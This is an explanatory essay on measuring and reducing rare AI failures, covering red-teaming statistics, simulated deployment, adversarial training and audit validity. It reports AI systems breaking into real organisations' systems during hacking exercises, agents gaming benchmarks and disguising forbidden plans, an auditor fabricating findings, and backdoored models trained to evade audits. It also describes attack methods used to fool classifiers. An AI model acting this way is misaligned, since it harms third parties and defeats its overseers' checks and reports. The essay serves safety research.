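If N independent tests find no failures and N is large, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. Perez and colleagues ran half a million tests in their main experiment. If that many tests found no failures, the bound would be about six in a million.

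Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. Half a million tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of six in a million, which would mean 6,000 failures a day at one billion queries. The true number could be far lower, or zero. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take about three billion tests without a failure, or three days of traffic.

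The limit applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. If an attacker model wrote the tests, the limit is on how often the target fails on that attacker's messages. It can still be used to limit failures in use if the attacker writes every failing input at least k times as often as users do, because the failure rate in use is then at most 1/k of the attack success rate. With k = 1,000, half a million tests without a failure would limit failures in use to six in a billion. At a billion messages a day, that is at most six failures a day instead of 6,000.

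This is probably the best case for treating a clean search as stronger evidence than a clean random sample. But the developer has to know that k is at least 1,000 for failures that nobody has found yet. If there is even one kind of failure that the attacker never triggers, k is zero and the search puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Attackers that learn from earlier results also write tests that aren't independent, so the 3/N rule doesn't strictly apply.

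### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only failures discards information, because some of the tests that passed may have come close to failing. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a bad reply to a given message its elicitation probability. They use the riskiest messages in a small sample to forecast how risky the worst message will be in a much larger sample.

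Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one message in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n, so it shrinks by about the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. If the riskiest message in 100 draws a nut recipe one time in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000, then −log Q(n) in base 10 falls from 6 to 4, or by one third. Two more falls of one third give 2.67 and 1.78, so the riskiest message in 10,000 should draw a nut recipe about one time in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one time in 60.

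The method converts each elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Because the fit uses only the ten highest scores, typical messages don't influence the forecast.

Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If 100,000 messages each have a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a bad reply, at least one bad reply is almost certain, although no single message looks dangerous. For n messages, the chance of at least one is

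1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ)

The main experiments covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of settings, with samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

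The average error over the wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. Because the line is fitted to ten points, the forecast depends heavily on which queries are in the sample.

Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts of misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, by varying the instructions a company might give the model. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

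These figures measure how well the method extrapolates from a small sample to a larger one of the same kind. For the misuse forecasts, a language model wrote both the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same prompt. Jones and colleagues assume the two distributions are identical, but they say that real adversaries may adapt and real users may find new uses. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. A single day of heavy traffic, at a billion queries, would be 2,000 times as large as a test of half a million, which is beyond the range they checked.

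The forecasts can still help with red-teaming. A tester with a fixed budget might have to choose between many queries from a cheap attacker and a few from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better attacker 63% of the time, against 54% for always picking the one that was more often the better choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

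### Probabilities too small to sample

Forecasting assumes that the tail continues in a regular way. Low-probability estimation tries to measure the tail directly, either by importance sampling or from the model's internal activations. Importance sampling did better in Hilton's comparison of these two methods on small models.

Wu and Hilton could compute the weights because they had made up the input distributions. They used strings such as random English words, with each word chosen independently, so p(x) was a simple product of the word probabilities. They also knew the right answers because they had run each model on more than four billion inputs per distribution. A developer working with real conversations doesn't know the input distribution or the right answers.

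Like red-teaming, importance sampling also has to find at least some failing inputs. If the search finds none, the estimated probability of failure is zero. To show that this limit comes from searching rather than estimation, Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled string that nobody can practically reverse. Finding an input that produces one particular string is infeasible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

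Their best method based on activations does not use search. It splits the model's final activation on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs as if the two were independent, so n real inputs give n² combinations. If the first part favours failure on one input in 1,000, and the second part does so on a different one in 1,000, the method can estimate a one-in-a-million chance of failure without seeing an input where both do. The estimate will be wrong if the parts are not independent.

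Later work makes the ranking of these methods less certain. Wu and Hilton's measure of accuracy couldn't handle estimates of exactly zero, and many of the importance-sampling estimates were zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using the known answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't have those answers. They evaluate the unadjusted estimates with a measure that stays finite at zero.

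The paper also proposes a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the steps before it, and those six probabilities are much easier to estimate than the single small one. The method starts with a population of activations and keeps those closest to producing the unwanted word. It then copies them with slight variations and repeats with a stricter cut-off until the word appears.

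When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat all the older ones on two of the three small models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing for catastrophes might prefer overestimates. Their own method sometimes gave estimates that were far too low when its approximation of the model's activations was wrong in the tail.

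Estimating how often a fixed prompt draws a harmful reply is easier than predicting failures in real use. Angell and colleagues, whose work Parulekar and Liu summarise, steer a copy of the model so that harmful replies become more likely, then reweight the results. The weights compare the probabilities of the same reply under the original and steered models, both of which a developer can compute. The hard part of predicting failures in use is estimating how likely users are to write the prompt.

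None of this is close to ready for a deployed system. All the failures in the small-model experiments were single words. Wu and Hilton suggest that a more realistic failure, such as writing buggy code, could be defined as any case where another model answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. That would bring back the problem of judging whether an output is a failure.

### Searching for ordinary kinds of message

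It is easier to estimate how often users write a certain kind of message than how often they write an exact sentence. The recipe website's developer can't say how likely a particular question about marzipan is, but she can count the conversations in her logs where a user mentions an allergy and later asks about a cake. If the attacker's results were grouped into categories like this, she could weight each category by how often it occurs.

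In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user messages that often cause failures. They describe each category in plain language, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. They argue that fixed sets of test prompts are too small to catch rare failures, while methods that optimise a single prompt find wording so specific that no real user is likely to type it. A category that often causes failures is a more plausible source of failures in real use, because many differently worded messages belong to it.

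The search was built from 1.4 million queries in public datasets. A model listed ten attributes of each query, such as its topic, tone and format. One model was then trained to write categories, and another to write realistic queries within a category. For each principle the target should follow, such as not being sexist, a separate reward model scores how badly a reply violates it.

Rahn and colleagues give two search algorithms:

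- Category-level reinforcement learning trains the model that writes categories. It proposes a category, the query model writes messages that fit, and the target replies. Categories whose replies score badly become more likely. The model that writes the messages doesn't change, so the search can't improve its score by polishing the wording.
- Query-category iteration trains nothing. It keeps a small pool of the messages that drew the worst replies and asks a strong model what they have in common. The answer becomes a new category. The algorithm then tries messages that fit only some of its attributes, along with messages from random categories, and puts the worst results back into the pool.

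In the recipe example, the second algorithm might start with the category "mentions an allergy, asks about a cake, wants a numbered list". If responses were just as bad when the message didn't ask for a numbered list, the algorithm would tend to drop that attribute.

In every setting, both algorithms found worse categories than random sampling, using about 100,000 queries to the target each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, tested on a principle against advocating AI supremacy, the worst category averaged 2.87 with random sampling, 10.9 with query-category iteration and 11.7 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually finished with slightly higher scores, but query-category iteration needed fewer queries to find something bad.

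Those numbers are reward model scores with no fixed unit, not failure rates. The coverage is also narrower than "12 principles and seven models" suggests. Rahn and colleagues scored all 12 principles on one model and three of the principles on four models. The other three models, all versions of Claude, appear only as examples.

The examples are the most persuasive part of the paper by Rahn and colleagues, because the messages are so ordinary. To find them, the researchers added a filter that gave the lowest score to any message that openly asked for bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended illegal contraband when asked for useful items for surviving prison. Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a long timeline of future technology.

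How much a category contributes to the failure rate in use depends on two things:

p(category) × failure rate within the category

The algorithms search only for bad replies within a category, so they may well favour narrow categories that few people's messages fit. The timeline example requires a particular language, topic, format and time span. The summary by Rahn and colleagues compares random sampling to simulating a deployment, but the query data came from public collections, some several years old. In their main results, they don't check any category against the traffic of a live service. A developer with logs could do this fairly easily and learn whether the method finds failures that users meet.

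### Tests built from real usage

A developer who runs an older model can avoid the weights by taking her tests from its conversations. OpenAI researchers described this approach in 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it at length in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then labels the replies, and the share of replies with a given problem is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model.

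The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the results.

One comparison comes close to testing whether known failures predict new ones. It uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts from real users that made earlier models misbehave. For problems whose rate in use changed by at least half, results on these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Simulated deployment was right 92% of the time on the same problems. The comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual or violent material, and includes few cases. But real users' prompts should resemble ordinary use more closely than an attacker model's messages do.

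Simulated deployment also gave reasonable estimates of failure rates, usually within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were more accurate on 11 of 20 problems than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they were no better overall. Among the 11 problems whose rates changed by at least half, its forecasts were more accurate on eight. So the method seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

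The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from technical differences between the simulation and the live system, and less of it from changes in what users wrote. Without the technical differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the method, but the releases were only months apart, and a model with new abilities might attract different requests.

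Real conversations also give the model few signs that it is being tested, which reduces the problem of evaluation awareness. For agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. A model shown one real and one simulated transcript then did no better than chance at identifying the real one.

The agreement between forecast and outcome is weak evidence that the grader is right, because the same grader produced both numbers and a failure it can't recognise would be missing from both. Other data from the live service may not help much. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that measures such as clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system serves the company that runs it, not whether it helps users check its answers.

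Simulated deployment is also a random sample, so the 3/N rule limits what it can exclude. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest choosing conversations where trouble is more likely and correcting for that choice with importance weighting. The weights are easier to find here because the conversations come from a known sample of real traffic.

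Outside researchers don't have the logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across five OpenAI models, WildChat predicted most failure rates to within about a factor of ten, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the problems most closely tied to agents as for the others. Few people were using chatbots as agents when the data was collected, so larger errors are to be expected for those problems.

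Sheahan and Carroll also found some evidence in favour of automated audits. They ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found fault with their replies to WildChat messages, and compared this with a published ranking from Petri, whose scenarios are entirely artificial. For 11 models that appeared in both, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. An audit that searches for extreme behaviour may therefore provide information about ordinary behaviour too. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults, such as complying too readily, may drive much of Petri's overall score. In that case the agreement would not be evidence that Petri predicts rare and serious failures.

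### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic has had to compare its audits with real harm. In July 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Each model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the exercises. These incidents are separate from the one in AISI's testing.

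Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

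According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic first described the incidents as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it has since changed its mind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, names two alignment problems. One is motivated reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that the internet was real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both in earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

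So the audits had found the right kinds of problem. Anthropic's September assessment gives examples: Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then rationalized doing it in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. But the categories are so broad that "motivated reasoning" covers both price-fixing in a simulation and an attack on a real company, and Anthropic made the connection only afterwards. A developer who read those system cards would have had little reason to expect a malicious package on the public internet.

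Anthropic says the audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. In the weighting formula, q(x) was zero for that situation, so running the existing audits more often would not have helped.

Anthropic's later work also shows how much the measured frequency depends on where one looks.

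| Where Anthropic looked | Runs with serious harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 only | 82% of 150 |
| Real exercises where Claude might have had internet access | 6 of about 141,000 |
| Wider review of transcripts, including the fourth incident | 7 of about 481 million |

The lower two rows combine several models, and the simulation counts some actions, such as faking an identity, that are less serious than the incidents. The gap is still very large, but none of the three figures is a failure rate in real use. Anthropic warns that 82% is probably too high even for the exercise, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. It doesn't know how often real users create the same conditions, though it thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

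Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 in a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face, and the model never carried out the attack. If this had been the only cybersecurity scenario in its audits, Mythos 5 would have had a clean record, even though it had attacked real systems and failed another simulation most of the time. A clean result therefore means little unless the developer has tested many different scenarios.

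Real events can mislead too, because each happened only once. The internal research model looked fairly responsible when it stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped in only about 5% of runs. This suggests that it stopped largely by luck and that the incident alone made it look safer than it was.

Comparing predictions with events also requires someone to notice the events. The office of US Rep. Casar points out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January incident took even longer to find, because the first review had missed a set of transcripts. A developer who doesn't look through her logs may conclude that her audits predicted real use perfectly, because she doesn't know about the failures they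 missed.

Anthropic has added hacking exercises like these to its tests before release, and says that other gaps probably remain. To look for them, its researchers have been imagining deployments in which an agent's failure would do harm, then simulating them in Petri. The simulations may cover situations that earlier audits left out, but they can't show how often those situations will arise. A developer would still need data from real use to decide which failures to worry about most.

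## Whether training on found failures removes the wider problem

If a developer finds that her recipe assistant recommends marzipan to people with nut allergies, she can train it on corrected replies, and it will almost certainly stop recommending marzipan. But the assistant could learn several different lessons from those corrected conversations. It could learn to avoid the word "marzipan", which would fix only the cases the attacker model found. It could learn to check the whole conversation for allergies, which would fix the wider problem of recommending foods that users are allergic to. Or it could learn never to mention nuts to anyone, which would protect people with nut allergies but frustrate other users.

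Retesting the assistant on the old conversations can't show which of these lessons it learned. A test about pesto would reveal the first, and a request for almond biscuits from someone with no allergy would reveal the third.

### The ideal and the loop

Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(θ, x) for the penalty its reply to input x deserves. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over a training distribution D:

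min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D

Adversarial training aims at the worst input instead:

min over θ of max over x of L(θ, x)

The attacker performs the inner maximization by searching for the input with the highest penalty, and training performs the outer minimization. If both steps were exact and the final value were low, no input could produce a seriously bad reply.

No attacker can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers work in rounds. The attacker searches for failures, a judge labels them, the developer retrains the model on corrected versions, and the attacker starts again on the new model. Each round reduces the penalty only on inputs that have been found. For all other inputs, the developer relies on the model to generalise. Developers usually stop when the attacker finds very little, which may mean that few failures are left or that the attacker can't find the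 ones that remain.

### Redwood's injury experiment

Redwood Research tried training on found failures in 2022, using a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and Redwood counted any new injury to a character as a catastrophe. Redwood left the story-writing model unchanged and trained a classifier to detect injuries. The system sampled sentences from the model until the classifier accepted one, so an attacker had to get an injury past the classifier.

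The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled examples based on fan fiction. Three rounds of attacks produced about 19,000 more. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 then paraphrased them. In the last round, contractors rewrote violent passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. Clicking a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score, and the contractor had to choose one that kept the injury.

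People labelled the passages throughout. In his AXRP interview, Ziegler explains that if Redwood had had a model that could detect whether a rewritten passage still contained an injury, it should have used that model as the classifier. His interviewer objected that an automated attacker could still help by finding passages for people to label, and Ziegler agreed.

According to the final version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, training on all the attacks doubled the time contractors needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant.

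Adversarial training produced no measurable gain on ordinary stories. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences introduced an injury. An earlier version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* puts the rate at 0.003% with the first classifier and 0.002% after adversarial training. That difference is not meaningful, because each classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. Nearly all the improvement over having no filter came from ordinary training and a very strict threshold, which accepted a sentence only if the classifier gave it less than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury.

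The strict threshold rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters saw hardly any loss of quality. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, and Ziegler expects such caution to reduce quality more on tasks with fewer good answers.

Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive. It had hoped for a system that never described an injury, as far as anyone could tell, but random sampling still found some. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier let it through, giving it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

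Ziegler says the gains were mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. The contractors had relied on a few tactics, and the team suspected that the classifier had partly learned what the contractors' attacks looked like. A classifier like that is harder to fool with the same tool but no better at recognising injuries in other text. More frequent retraining might have helped, because once a classifier rejects everything that looks like an attack, the only attacks that succeed look like ordinary text, and training on those should improve it on ordinary text too.

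The experiment is still weak evidence that adversarial training can't work. The injury classifier was small and could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. Ziegler expects the catastrophes that matter most to require a specific, coherent series of actions, which a model is unlikely to take by accident. If so, a capable model might avoid them more easily than the classifier avoided misreading ambiguous sentences. He also recommends defining the catastrophe narrowly and training against a wider category, to leave a safety margin. Redwood's definition was so broad that many of the "catastrophes" were borderline cases.

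### Training the attacker and the target together

A fixed attacker soon stops producing useful training data for a target that keeps improving. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained the attacker and the target in alternation, starting from copies of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model and about 2,400 prompts written by people. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to ones that had worked before. One reward model scored the target's replies for safety, and another scored them for helpfulness. The next attacker trained on the prompts that drew unsafe replies, while the target trained only on those of its own replies that scored well on both measures.

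After four rounds, the share of unsafe replies on a separate set of adversarial prompts had dropped from 31.4% to 4.8% according to the safety reward model, and from 17.2% to 8.0% according to human raters. The reward model therefore flagged more replies than the raters did before training, and fewer afterwards. It may miss some of the subtler failures that remain in a fairly safe model, since it also flagged fewer replies than people did from ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same prompts, and neither had trained against it. The change could also mean that the target had learned to produce replies that the reward model wrongly scores as safe.

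The improvement carried over to a set of prompts from another company, Anthropic, on which human raters marked 4.9% of replies as unsafe, compared with 12.1% before training. This is reasonable evidence that the training fixed more than the failures exposed by the attacker's own prompts, though both test sets consist of single messages of a familiar kind.

How the attacker works also affects what the target learns. Ge and colleagues tried replacing their attacker with a method that adds an optimised string of odd characters to a harmful request. This method drew the most unsafe replies in the first round. After one round of retraining, the strings lost much of their effect, but the target was only slightly safer against requests in normal language. The target could apparently learn to spot the strings without learning much about harmful requests.

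The attacker's success rate fell from about 30% in the first two rounds to 10% in the fourth, when there were too few unsafe replies to train it on. Ge and colleagues suggest bringing in people or other attack methods at that point.

Online self-play is a more continuous version. The attacker and defender both update throughout reinforcement learning, and one model may play both roles. If the game is zero-sum and the defender has a perfectly safe strategy available, no attack can succeed once the two sides reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This would solve the min-max problem, but training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safe" still means whatever the judge accepts. A defender can also win by refusing every request, so the reward has to include helpfulness on harmless requests.

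The loss in helpfulness from training on found failures varies. In MART, the helpfulness score was 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first. Skye and Eam saw a clearer loss when they gave GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to repair a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that no longer refused harmful requests. On questions the agent had kept for the end, judgments that the model had given harmful help fell from 470 of 663 to one, but needless refusals rose from none of 348 to 25, or about 7%.

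The agent was supposed to keep that increase within five percentage points. Its chosen version did so on the practice questions but exceeded the limit on the final ones, even though both sets came from the same two public collections, which made this an easy test of generalisation. Google's official version gave harmful help in 26 of the 663 judgments and refused needlessly in eight of the 348, so the repaired model was safer but also more inclined to refuse.

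### Working out the class from one example

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of a failure and tries to work out what class it belongs to. The agent forms a hypothesis about why the failure happened, then writes variations that each change at most two things. For each variation, Bloom generates messages that might bring out the failure, and the agent also produces harmless counterparts. The agent uses the results to form its next hypothesis. Given the marzipan conversation, it might try mentioning the allergy in an earlier message, then replacing the marzipan with pesto, and pair each variation with a similar conversation in which nobody has an allergy.

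The agent sets aside about a tenth of its hypotheses, choosing ones that are very different from the rest, and trains the target on most of the others. It adjusts the mix of harmful, harmless and ordinary training data over many attempts. The goal is a failure rate below 5% and at most a one-point loss on tests of general ability, with as few needless refusals as possible.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, to 5.3% on the hypotheses it had set aside. On an independent sycophancy benchmark, the rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the 42% rate suggests that what the agent treated as sycophancy was only part of the problem. A developer who saw only the 5.3% figure would think the problem was nearly gone.

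Zhang and colleagues also tried something closer to the plain loop. They generated ten times as many messages as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst replies, corrected those replies and trained on them. For jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks, the failure rate on held-out hypotheses was still 12.7%, well short of the goal. They think A3 does better because it adapts its messages to earlier results and keeps rebalancing the training data. Collecting the worst failures therefore seems much less effective than finding the boundary of the class.

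A3 had less success with Llama-3.1-8B, which easily lost other skills during training. The settings the researchers had tuned by hand for Qwen cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by making 85% of the training data ordinary material, but then sycophancy fell by only a little over two percentage points.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

A3 can change the training data and settings within a fixed procedure. Chen and colleagues built agents that can also invent the training method. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on one kind of failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, propose methods, train a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and share the results. The ten kinds of failure include deception, sycophancy, power seeking, jailbreaks and invented facts.

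Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents know their names but never see the questions. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents try to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. A method that fixes one version of a failure but doesn't improve the others therefore scores zero. When Chen and colleagues instead let the agents optimise a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

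The best method for reducing deception shows how training can target a class of failures. The target, a small Gemma model, would state a fact correctly and then contradict it under pressure from the user. The agents trained it to give the same answer with and without pressure. They also used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so the model couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. This achieved 82% of the possible improvement. The best human proposal for reducing deception used the same central idea.

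For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. This is stronger evidence for some failures than for others. The extra benchmark for jailbreaks used an unfamiliar family of attacks, but the one for power seeking used unseen games from a collection the agents were already optimising against. Petri audits, in which an auditor model made up its own scenarios, showed improvement in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

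A side experiment shows the risk of relying on the benchmarks alone. Chen and colleagues required the agents to propose more novel methods for two of the failures. For sycophancy, the winning novel method beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audits, where it was barely better than no training. For power seeking, the novel method matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks but was far safer in the audits.

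Twenty-eight human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favored the agents, who could learn from every result, while the researchers had to submit each idea without trying it out. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct. It still shows the value of cheap trial and error, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

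Scores for following detailed instructions fell after the repair of each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was small enough to pass the study's check for lost abilities, which could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. If the repairs had no effect on this skill and the ten results were independent, the chance of ten falls would be about one in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, because the tests used the same prompts and some of the same models, but the decline is probably real. Anthropic published the study in August 2026 with "reliably" in the title, and the fuller version's title omits it.

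Some agents also tried to cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

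In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some initial training relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it tried more than 50 sets. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

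This result is striking for so little data, but it covers only the same ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether any of their repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well run next.

### Could training hide the behaviour?

Some experimental evidence supports Google DeepMind's concern that a model may learn to misbehave in ways its judge can't detect. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training can teach a model with a planted backdoor to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

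Later work supports this conclusion. AuditBench, Anthropic's collection of models with implanted behaviours, includes some that were further trained to withstand audits. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites AuditBench's finding that the auditing systems developers use in practice largely fail against these models. So training can hide a behaviour from a good auditor, at least when that is the aim.

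Evidence that ordinary safety training has this effect by accident is weaker. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models against covert actions in 2025, part of the improvement came from the models' greater awareness of being tested. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness also rose after alignment training on a broad range of important situations, though this account is second-hand. Redwood's injury classifier suggests how this could happen without any intention to deceive. If attacks have a recognisable style, a model can easily score well by behaving well only when that style is present.

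Developers can check for this directly. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the target more likely to suspect it was being tested. This would rule out the most obvious kind of hiding, though a model might learn to keep its suspicions out of its answers. If an overseer could work out what a model would do on inputs nobody can produce, relaxed adversarial training would go further by penalising that behaviour.

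Better auditors would help too. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate targets with hidden instructions to misbehave. At first they rewarded each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target. Half the training cases came from a separate exercise meant to reduce false alarms. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the improvement carried over to AuditBench's models. If developers then train new models against the better auditor, however, that training still rewards the models for getting past it.

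### Training against an audit uses it up

Once a developer has trained the recipe assistant to pass an audit, she can no longer learn much from a pass about how it handles allergies in general, even if she doesn't suspect it of hiding anything. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce an aligned one. She has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass.

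Of 100 hypothetical models, ten are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and nine from each group pass a test for misalignment. If a developer saves the test until the end, discards every model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If she makes passing the test part of the training objective, training will probably make the small change that lets a misaligned model pass, and the chance stays near 10%. According to the essay, this second figure is a judgment about how training behaves and can't be derived from the assumptions.

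A developer who keeps the test back has to train five or six models on average to get one that passes, because only 18 of the 100 do. The benefit also shrinks quickly with a weaker test. If aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, which is about what Shlegeris expects from red-teaming, passing raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 18%. If only 1% of ideas work, the same test raises it from 1% to about 2%. The essay suggests that several independent tests could together be as good as one very strong test.

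Another objection, from a commenter, is that the ideas may succeed or fail together. If alignment is easy, most of them work. If it is hard, almost none do, and a developer could discard model after model without ever reaching a good one. The essay's author agrees that the approach helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but expects some to fail even if alignment is easy.

Real development falls between the two strategies, because developers use each result to decide what to try next. The main experiments by Chen and colleagues show a good way to limit the damage. The agents optimised one set of benchmarks, and the researchers used another to choose among the leading methods and saved the Petri audits for a final check. In the 60-hour trial, Petri was the target of the search, so the 65% score is weaker evidence than the audits in the main experiments, even though the model was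 far more important.

A held-out audit is hard to keep separate from training for long. Suppose one shows that the repaired assistant still recommends pesto to people with nut allergies. The developer could discard the assistant and start again, which is feasible when training takes half an hour on one GPU but not for a leading company's main model. She could add pesto to the training data, but then she couldn't use the audit to determine whether the assistant had learned about nuts or only about pesto. Or she could look for the cause. If users in the training data always mentioned the allergy in their latest message, she could correct that throughout the data without using the audit's conversations. She would still need a new audit to check whether the correction worked.

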